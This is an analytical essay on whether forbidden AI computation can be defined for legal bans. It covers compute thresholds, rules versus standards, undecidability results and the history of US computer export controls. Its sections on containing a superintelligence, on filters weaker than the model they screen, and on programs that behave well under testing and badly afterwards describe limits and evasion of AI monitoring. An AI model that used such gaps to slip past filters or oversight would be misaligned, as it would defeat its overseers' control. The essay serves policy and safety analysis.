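# Can a dangerous class of computation be defined precisely enough to prohibit?

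## What a definition of forbidden computation has to do

Governments have long restricted particular machines and software. Some proposals about artificial intelligence would go further and forbid a kind of computing, such as training a model above a certain size or building a system that outperforms people at most mental work. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill in September 2026, and a campaign is under way to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Every ban of this kind needs a definition that separates forbidden from permitted computing.

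*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on superintelligence and law, compares pre-emptive AI bans with the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. A ban on a class of computation depends more on its definition than a ban on uranium enrichment does. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium has most of the information they need, but finding ten thousand AI chips reveals far less, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or predict the shapes of proteins. The code that trains a small, permitted model may also differ from the code for a huge, forbidden one in only a few settings, and the same engineers may write both.

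### Programs, training runs and inference

A program is a finite list of instructions written in a formal language, and its behaviour is what happens when a computer carries them out. Whether the program's text contains a certain instruction is a syntactic property, which anyone can check without running the program. Whether the program ever sends a file over the internet is a semantic property, because it depends only on what the program does when run. Two programs can behave identically and have almost no code in common, and changing one character can completely alter a program's behaviour. People who draft bans care about behaviour but would much rather check text. Checking text can't always establish how a program behaves, because some yes-or-no questions about behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every program.

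AI models widen the gap between a program's text and its behaviour. A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training run rather than by a programmer. In pretraining, the program predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. It repeats this over a body of text that covers much of the internet. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and skills with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at a task. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to produce it.

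Inference means running the trained model to answer a question, normally without changing its weights. Much of the arithmetic is the same as in training, and inference also happens during training, because reinforcement learning needs the model to produce attempts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, traces how quickly the balance between pretraining and later computation shifted. When lawmakers first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining accounted for about 99 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent. Models had also begun to do better on many tasks when given more time to think, so part of a system's ability came from computation after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether, if a future model keeps learning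 while customers use it, all of that use would count as training.

### Who has to use the definition

A developer needs to know whether a run is prohibited before starting it. Frontier systems, the most capable of their day, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, a person who breaks the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison. Courts in Europe and the United States also insist that laws give advance notice of what they prohibit. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces this demand to the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

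Judges rule after the event, with witnesses, documents and time, and they can consider what a law was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, cites an 1868 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a ban on obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier. Courts can therefore apply somewhat imprecise wording, and to some extent they must, because even a precise term can become vague when an unforeseen case arises. Schauer discusses this problem, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture". "Training" may become vague in this way if models start to learn after release.

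An automatic detector, meaning software or hardware that watches a data centre for forbidden jobs, has to classify a job while it is running, using measurements alone and no witness testimony. It can err by flagging a harmless job (a false positive) or missing a forbidden one (a false negative). An engineer cannot build a detector around wording such as "reckless development", which a judge could apply without much trouble, because it doesn't specify anything to measure.

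### Four tests

The needs of these three users come down to four tests of a definition:

1. It tracks the danger.
2. A developer can apply it in advance.
3. An outsider can measure it.
4. It still holds when people redesign their work around it.

The legal literature already covers most of what such a definition has to do. Schuett derives six requirements from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. By flexible he means able to accommodate technical progress, which happens even when nobody is trying to evade the law. A ban also gives people a reason to evade it. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues therefore include resilience to circumvention in their own list, along with tracking the risk, clarity and flexibility, in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*,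 a submission by the Institute for Law & AI to a California working group.

A definition can fail the first test by being over-inclusive, which means it catches harmless cases, or under-inclusive, which means it misses harmful ones. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a rule that does both. A railway station bans sleeping, plainly to stop people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train breaks the rule, but someone who moves in with all their luggage and sleeps elsewhere does not. A ban on living in the station would fix both problems but fail the third test, because a guard can see that someone is asleep but not where they live.

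In this example, sleep is a proxy, something observable that the rule uses in place of the feared harm. AI law relies on proxies too. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe; it was a rough way to identify the next generation of models. They accept proxies in general, which are common in law, but argue that this one was already becoming less closely tied to the danger.

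A clear number is weakest on the fourth test. Developers have a reason to stay just below a threshold that triggers a costly duty, and the way regulators count can make that easier. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), some counting practices in earlier official and industry proposals would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the total.

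### What a definition can name

A drafter can attach the prohibition to any of seven things.

- Hardware, such as chips above a stated performance. Chips are physical, and an inspector can count them before anyone switches them on. They are also dual use in the plainest sense: one chip serves harmless and harmful work alike.
- A quantity of computation, such as training compute, with a threshold at which the rule begins to apply. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and as strongly correlated with ability among models of a given type. The correlation weakens when ability comes from something other than a bigger training run.
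- The function of software, such as encrypting messages. Functional wording holds however anyone writes the code, but it spreads easily. The EU's first draft of its AI Act described software that generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this took in almost all software.
- The capability of a model, meaning what it can do when tested. Nothing else on the list lies so close to the danger. The trouble is timing, since a capability emerges during the very training that a ban should prevent.
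- An activity, such as using AI to do AI research. A ban on an activity can bite before a dangerous product exists, but the activity may look exactly like ordinary engineering.
- A purpose. Only purpose separates a hired security tester from a burglar with the same break-in tool, yet no instrument measures it, and people can change their minds once the run is over.
- The actor, such as any company that spends more than a stated sum. Auditors can check accounts. A company's size, however, tells them little about what its computers are doing.

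Capability is the obvious basis for a ban on dangerous AI, and Sanders and Casar chose it. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill is over-inclusive because AI already in use has the traits it would ban. *From Slaves to Synths?* finds moral clarity in laws of this type but doubts that lawyers can easily define likeness to a human mind in computational terms. Schuett considers capabilities in general to be precise, but his examples are abilities that a system either has or lacks, such as moving physical objects. He expects any definition of general intelligence to be highly vague. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property has legal consequences for a developer,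 the developer has an incentive not to look, and the public currently learns about such properties largely from developers.

Defining forbidden computation by activity is difficult because the work involved is ordinary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists ways in which AI has already helped to make AI, including finding better optimisation algorithms, designing a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new systems and running experiments. The forbidden process can also be spread across several places. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement that operates through AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, and its defining feature is that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An inspector who looked at any single job would not see this, because it happens across a whole organisation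 over months.

Definitions by use, which are similar to definitions by purpose, can also be too broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, banking and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its text as plausibly covering a small business that advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. They propose defining the law's scope by actor instead, arguing that the companies at the frontier change far more slowly than their models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

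*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047, leans the other way. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report cautions that thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, may miss key players, and suggests that training compute may be the most attractive option. The warning about headcount applies only partly to a spending test, since a small staff can spend a great deal. A more awkward problem for a prohibition is that a company's size can settle whom to supervise but not what the company must not do. Even the $1 billion test needs a definition of the research being funded, and the sample wording defines it by the aim of reaching abilities comparable to "typical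 human cognition", so the definition still depends on purpose and capability.

Most drafters combine elements. Schuett recommends this because each added element excludes some harmless cases, and gives the example of a law on facial recognition (an application) for police use that relies on supervised learning (a technique). California's current statute does something similar. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes a definition of "large frontier developer" that requires both work on a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million. However, each added condition is another that a dangerous project might fail to meet.

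### Rules and standards

A drafter must also decide whether the definition will fix the line between permitted and forbidden computation in advance or leave it to later judgment. Lawyers call the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a requirement to "drive in a reasonable and prudent manner" is a standard. Montana had a speed law of roughly the second kind until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1998.

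Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right line beforehand. Standards cost more to use, both for people who are deciding how to act and for the court that judges them later. The cost of creation falls once and the cost of use falls every time, so the number of uses matters. Let $C_R$ and $C_S$ be the costs of creating the rule and the standard, $a_R$ and $a_S$ the costs of applying each of them once, and $n$ the number of applications. The rule is then cheaper overall when

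$$n > \frac{C_R - C_S}{a_S - a_R}.$$

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, so a court or agency could judge each case of frontier training on its merits, as a standard requires. But a detector that checks every job in a data centre applies its definition constantly and cannot use a standard at all. Courts and agencies also decide what a standard requires only after people have acted, which may be too late if the act could do irreversible harm. Kaplow observes that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

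*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from whether that detail is set before or after the act. A rule can therefore be very coarse, as a single FLOP threshold is, and a standard can become finely detailed once courts have decided enough cases.

Rules also become outdated, and LawAI considers quantitative thresholds especially likely to. It wants lawmakers to be able to update them quickly and easily. Bommasani and colleagues, who call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", would let policymakers replace the metric as well as the number. Each revision makes the rule match the danger somewhat better again, but developers planning next year's training run lose some of the advance notice they were relying on.

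## Checking whether membership can be decided

A ban may define the forbidden class by what programs do, such as building a more capable AI. For almost any definition of this kind, an inspector could not always work out whether a given program belongs to the class, even with the program's full text, a perfectly clear definition and unlimited time. The proofs take only a few lines each, and most of the disagreement about what they mean for AI is over their assumptions.

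### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it isn't always clear from a program's code which it will do. For example, a program that searches for an exception to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. The halting problem is to determine, from the code of any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly in a finite time for every program and input.

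A modern version of the argument supposes that someone has written a perfect checker, H. A programmer uses H as a component of a new program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When the programmer gives Contrary its own text, Contrary does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is therefore wrong in either case, so there is no perfect checker.

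The proof holds however fast or sophisticated H is, even if H is a very capable AI, because an AI running on a computer is itself a program. But the proof shows only that every checker fails on some program, so a checker could still be right about every program that anyone wants to run.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to other properties of a program's behaviour. He proved that every non-trivial property is undecidable if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input, with "never finishes" counted as an output. Two programs that match on every input therefore either both have such a property or both lack it. Non-trivial means that at least one program has the property and at least one does not.

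In symbols, let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, which is undefined on inputs where $p$ never finishes, and let $S$ be the set of programs with the property. Suppose $S$ contains some but not all programs, and that whenever $\varphi_p = \varphi_q$, $p$ and $q$ are both in $S$ or both outside it. Then no algorithm can decide, for every $p$, whether $p \in S$.

The proof shows by reduction that any method for deciding the property could also be used to solve the halting problem. Here, "forbidden" programs are those with the property, and all others are "permitted".

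1. Suppose that a checker C correctly sorts every program into forbidden or permitted.
2. Take a program, Idle, that runs forever on every input. Assume that Idle is permitted. (If it is forbidden, swap the two words throughout, since a checker for one class is also a checker for the other.)
3. The property is non-trivial, so at least one program is forbidden. Call it Bad.
4. Now pick any program Q and any input x. Write a new program, T, that first runs Q on x and throws away the result, and then does exactly what Bad would do with whatever input T received.
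5. If Q stops on x, T reaches its second part and matches Bad on every input, so T is forbidden. If Q runs forever on x, T never reaches its second part and matches Idle, so T is permitted.
6. Give the text of T to C. The answer "forbidden" means that Q stops on x, and "permitted" means that it doesn't. C has solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so C cannot exist.

Nobody runs T at any point. Writing its text is easy, and C only has to read it.

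A ban on any program that "will build a better AI" could be made precise by forbidding any program that, on some input, outputs a model that beats today's best score on a fixed exam with a time limit. Some programs would do this and others, such as one that prints the date, would not, and the difference lies entirely in their outputs. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is forbidden. Clearer wording cannot fix this, because the definition is already exact.

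The statement "this job used more than N operations" is also about what happens when a program runs, but Rice's theorem does not cover it, because two programs can produce identical outputs with very different amounts of work. A meter can count operations as the job runs and stop it at N. A compute threshold is therefore decidable, at least once people agree on what to count, but the count is only a proxy for the danger.

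### Perfect virus detectors

Fred Cohen brought this style of argument into computer security. He defined a virus as any program that can spread by inserting copies of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), he imagined a detector, D, that classifies every program correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as clean. D would be wrong about this program, which does nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D classifies it as clean.

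A detector could watch what programs do instead of reading their code, but Cohen found this no easier. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version, gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a form a machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Most compilers can do this, so a behavioural detector would need a way to distinguish legitimate uses from others. A ban on software that helps produce its own successor would have the same problem, since ordinary programming tools do this routinely.

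Cohen concluded that defenders needed a substitute for the real definition. He said they had to define "potentially illegitimate use in a decidable and easily computable way" and accept some false positives and false negatives. He suggested, for example, reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, but warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

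Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but his proof leaves open the possibility that each virus has its own perfect detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) rules this out by showing that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even if the detector's designers have a sample and have analysed it completely. The virus changes form as it spreads, and its possible forms are so varied that every detector misclassifies at least one of them. The result also holds under a looser standard, which allows a detector to confuse one virus with another as long as it never flags an uninfected program.

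Both proofs concern detectors that must be right about every possible program, including programs nobody will ever write. Chess and White acknowledged that this matters little to users. The "innocent" program that defeats a detector closely resembles a real virus, and nobody would complain if the detector flagged it. Commercial products already wrongly flag enormous numbers of files that will never appear on anyone's computer. Chess and White saw no reason why a program could not detect even their own virus well enough for practical purposes. They thought the field lacked a formal account of "well enough" that would count only errors on programs people really have.

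Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several other undecidable questions about malicious software, including whether a program contains behaviour that appears only when some trigger occurs. This matters for any rule that relies on testing, because a program can behave well throughout a test and badly afterwards. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) draws the usual practical conclusion that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should redefine the problem. These results don't establish how well detectors work on real malware, which has to be measured.

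### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction behind Rice's theorem to AI, with a harmful action in the role of Bad. The paper defines a function Harm(R, D), which must determine whether a program R will harm people when its input D is the state of the world. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and performs a harmful action if T finishes. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the combined program does harm exactly when T halts. A correct Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem.

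The argument so far concerns arbitrary programs, but a superintelligence is one particular program. To apply the argument to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that the world can supply it with any program to run. If so, predicting the superintelligence would require predicting everything it might run.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes that assumption. Engineers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines but still outperforms people at every task they routinely face. People can in principle execute any program with pencil and paper, but they choose which calculations to do for reasons, so their behaviour isn't unpredictable in the sense the proof requires. CSER also argues that a question that can't be decided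 for arbitrary programs may still be decidable for a particular one, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

This reply seems right about the mathematics, but it is less reassuring about existing systems. Developers now routinely let AI agents write and run code, which is close to the ability CSER would have them leave out. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when computability theory does not rule out predicting them.

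Busy beavers, an example in the containment paper, show that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the simple machine that, among all those of a given size that eventually stop, leaves the most marks on its tape. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that a machine found in 1989 is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, and each larger size may need new ideas.

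The claim also became narrower between the preprint and the later article. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), the preprint, described containment as impossible in principle. The 2021 article says this only of "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most laws tolerate much larger error rates. But a low average error rate is less reassuring when people can choose programs that the method misclassifies.

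Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can recognise superintelligence in every program, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property and Rice's theorem applies to it. People might therefore not know when superintelligence had arrived. This is a difficulty for bans defined by capability. Lawmakers can avoid it by defining the ban by whether a particular system passes a fixed set of tests, which is a finite question with an answer. However, the tests show only what the system did on those occasions, which may be less than it can do.

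### Finite machines and time limits

The proofs concern idealised machines with unlimited memory, which no data centre has. A computer with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. Running it for $2^m$ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops, so the halting problem is decidable for real machines that receive no input.

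This doesn't help much in practice. One million bits, about 125 kilobytes, allow $2^{1,000,000}$ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add that checking a finite computer this way takes a much larger computer. That computer would need a still larger one to check it, so the largest computer always goes unchecked.

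A time limit in the definition is more useful. Whether a program will output a better model within N operations is decidable, because an inspector can run it for N operations and examine the output. But for frontier training, the inspector would have to carry out the forbidden run to discover that it was forbidden.

For some programs, there is also no method of prediction that takes far fewer operations than running them. Suppose a checker could predict what any program will do within N operations while using far fewer itself. A program could then run the checker on its own text and, still within N operations, do the opposite of what the checker predicted. This is Turing's argument with a limit on the number of operations. A meter that stops a job at N operations avoids this problem because it doesn't predict anything.

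### Refusing whatever is not proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that never approves a forbidden program and may refuse some harmless ones. Many programming languages have such a checker in their type system. Before a program runs, the type system confirms that it will never, for instance, try to multiply a name by a date. It also rejects some programs that would never have done so. Programmers accept this restriction because it eliminates a category of mistakes.

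The Linux operating system applies the idea to security. A feature called eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or expose private data, so a verifier examines each program before it runs. It traces the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable might hold. It accepts the program only if it can prove that every path ends and every use of memory stays within permitted bounds.

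The verifier rejects many harmless programs. Until 2019 it rejected almost all loops, even one that would clearly stop after ten iterations. It rejects any program with an unreachable instruction, even though that instruction can never run. It also rejects a safe program if checking all its paths would mean processing more than a million instructions. Sometimes a programmer includes the right safety check and the program still fails, because the compiler has rearranged the check into a form the verifier can't analyze. The programmer then rewrites the code until it passes. Researchers have also found bugs in the verifier that let unsafe programs through.

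eBPF programs are small, and the verifier only has to establish that they end and stay inside their memory. A training run is a much harder case. Nobody knows how to prove from the text of a training program that the resulting model will lack a dangerous ability, because the ability depends on weights that don't exist yet. A regulator who refused every training run without such a proof would currently refuse nearly all of them. Cohen noticed this tendency in systems that restrict the flow of information between users. Because they err on the side of caution, they block more and more legitimate sharing, and drift towards complete isolation. Licensing places a similar burden on the applicant, though officials can settle for evidence that falls short of proof.

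Melo and colleagues would change the AI so that proof becomes possible. They start with a finite set of components that provably have some desirable property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system has the property too. The property they care about most is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic in each layer, so it always finishes. If its input is $L$ bits long, a checker could in principle run it on all $2^L$ inputs and test each output with a "judge", a function that returns true if the output is acceptable and false if it isn't.

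That procedure is decidable but too slow for any realistic input. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it, and substituting an approved default whenever the judge returns false. Loops that never end can undo the guarantee. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers already cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which needs its own limit, such as a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state.

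A program that finishes on every input can still have undecidable properties if its inputs can be arbitrarily long, so halting guarantees less than the article's title implies. For example, a program could take a number $n$, simulate another program Q for $n$ steps, and misbehave only if Q has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but whether it ever misbehaves depends on whether Q halts. The exhaustive check on a neural network works because the network always halts and its input length is fixed.

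Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, and that the same method of construction can produce one that is provably misaligned. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A drafter who adopted their scheme would still have to write down which outputs are unacceptable, in a form a computer could apply.

### What checking costs

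Many undecidable questions become decidable if we restrict the programs or limit how long they run, but finding the answer may still take too long. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, in the input length $n$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient methods. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked efficiently, given suitable evidence. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but most researchers expect that it doesn't.

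Satisfiability is a standard example of a problem in NP. The task is to decide whether any setting of $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition on a given list. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try up to $2^n$ possibilities. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP.

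Diomidis Spinellis proved in 2003 that reliably identifying a virus of bounded length that changes its form is also NP-complete. He described a strain for which any reliable detector could be used to solve satisfiability. Cohen's proof relied on programs of unlimited length, but even when the virus's length is bounded, perfect detection is out of reach in practice unless P equals NP. Both results concern the worst case, so they do not imply that typical viruses are hard to find.

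Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no efficient obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what a person could learn by running it. For some functions, the text of any working program reveals something more. This helps inspectors a little, because it means access to code is sometimes more useful than access to a running system. But the functions in the proof are contrived, and the result doesn't rule out weaker kinds of hiding or hiding particular programs. It also doesn't provide a method for understanding deliberately scrambled code.

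A monitor also has to be affordable, so it normally has much less computing power than the system it watches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied how this disparity limits a filter that screens requests to a language model without access to the model's internal workings. The filter must let innocent requests through and stop those that would lead to harmful output. They proved that for some models there are harmful requests that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

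The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Sarah Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about models that cooperate with malicious users. These theorems cover every efficient filter, including ones slower than the model, and need only more basic assumptions, namely that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist. Another theorem, about filters on a model's output, holds in some settings even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

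These theorems show that bad cases exist. Sarah Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that stylised weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their results concern requests and answers, so they don't automatically apply to a device that looks for forbidden training in a data centre. But such a device would also have less computing power than the system it monitors. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety, and a similar lesson about access applies to the device. Giving a filter as much computing power as the model creates another problem, because somebody then has to make sure the filter is safe.

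### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results about how many steps a computation needs depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the best known of these was shown to be false in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables. It held that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, every method for solving a problem with $n$ variables needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. An OpenAI model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{\delta n}$ for every $\delta > 0$ (Cook 2026, in a post titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

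The refutation removes the support for every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis or its stronger variant, SETH, but it has no immediate effect on what a checker can do. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every possibility. The better of the algorithm's two versions still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

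The refutation also leaves P versus NP open, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. A running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still grow faster than every polynomial, so Spinellis's result is as strong as before. The filter theorems don't depend on the hypothesis either, because the cryptography behind them doesn't assume that breaking a code takes exponential time.

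A proof that P equals NP would leave Spinellis's reduction valid, but the reduction would no longer imply that reliable detection is slow. One-way functions could not exist, so the filter theorems would lose their basis. The theorems of Turing, Rice, Cohen, and Chess and White would still hold, because they depend on no unproved assumption about difficulty and apply even to a checker with unlimited time.

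## Defining by hardware performance: computer and chip export controls

A definition based on hardware does not require predicting what a program will do. A chip leaves the factory with a maximum speed, which its maker normally publishes. The United States has used such figures for more than three decades to decide which computers and chips need an export licence, so anyone drafting a limit on AI hardware can see how well earlier limits worked.

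A control list describes goods in technical terms, and exporters compare their products with the descriptions. If a product matches, the destination and the customer determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, officials apply a review policy that ranges from judging each case on its merits to presuming refusal, so a listing is milder than a ban.

The computer controls were meant to prevent military work, such as designing nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* lists the performance of computers that support selected military applications. But the same computers can forecast the weather, so the control list used speed as a proxy for military use.

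### Composite theoretical performance

In the 1990s, officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to put machines of very different designs on one scale. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, gives the calculation in three steps.

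1. Find the rate, $R$, at which each processor calculates. For floating-point hardware, this is the speed of its additions or its multiplications, whichever is faster.
2. Adjust for the length of the numbers, $WL$, in bits. The processor's theoretical performance is $TP = R \times (1/3 + WL/96)$, so a 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half.
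3. Add the processors together, fastest first, with a discount on every one after the first:

$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n.$$

The discount depends on how the processors are connected. If they have separate memories and fast enough links, $C$ is 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. A machine with 100 processors of 100 MTOPS each therefore has a CTP of 5,965 MTOPS rather than 10,000.

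An exporter could do all this on paper, using the manufacturer's certified speeds. The calculation treated processors as able to work simultaneously if that ability was claimed in a manual or brochure. The formula did not add together the performance of computers joined only by a local network, which mattered more once people began building powerful systems out of ordinary machines.

### Thresholds overtaken by ordinary computers

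The 1994 rule raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, and the United States was already seeking agreement on 2,000. Two years later the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained countries that posed a potential security or proliferation concern, including Russia and China.

In 1996, exporters could ship computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in Tier 3 without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised this limit to 12,300 that August, and the bureau raised it to 20,000 in March 2000. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that the president announced a limit of 28,000 in August 2000, effective immediately. The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) records the last increase, in 2002, to 190,000,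 which was 27 times the 1996 limit.

The limit rose over those six years because computers above it had become ordinary products, though the calculations needed to design a weapon had not become harder. In the 1999 rule, the bureau said that "widespread commercial availability" made machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable". The threshold had come to mark which computers the government could still hope to withhold rather than which ones were dangerous.

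The controls also affected consumer products. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop computer as powerful enough to come under US controls on supercomputers. In 2000 Japan's trade ministry applied export controls to Sony's PlayStation 2 games console because its graphics hardware might help to guide missiles. US officials later recalled many enquiries about the computer rules from ordinary owners of personal computers.

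Officials also revised the thresholds slowly and inconsistently. A 1998 defence law required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president reported to Congress in July 1999 that this level would rise to 6,500, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. Officials repeatedly overlooked another part of the regulations, which still referred to 500 MTOPS years after the main thresholds had passed that level. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective.

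### Adjusted peak performance

By 2006 officials had lost confidence in the formula as well as the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had acquired circuits for short operations, which are useful for sound and video. CTP counted these operations and so overstated the processors' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which officials considered far more important to national security.

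The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. Let $R_i$ be the peak speed of processor $i$ in trillions of these operations per second, and let $W_i$ be 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Then

$$APP = \sum_i W_i R_i,$$

measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The new threshold was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine made from ordinary processors needed 2.5 trillion. The bureau called the weight of 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared on real work.

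Officials had considered other measures since 1999, including a count of processors and formulas that included the speed of memory or of the links between processors. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed more confidential data from manufacturers. APP was easier to calculate than CTP and separated specialised machines from ordinary ones more clearly.

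Officials had chosen the limit of 0.75 WT partly by studying the computers that the US defence and energy departments used, and partly by considering which machines China could already build from ordinary parts. The limit still needed revision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* raised it in 2011, and the bureau raised it again in 2016.

### Total processing performance

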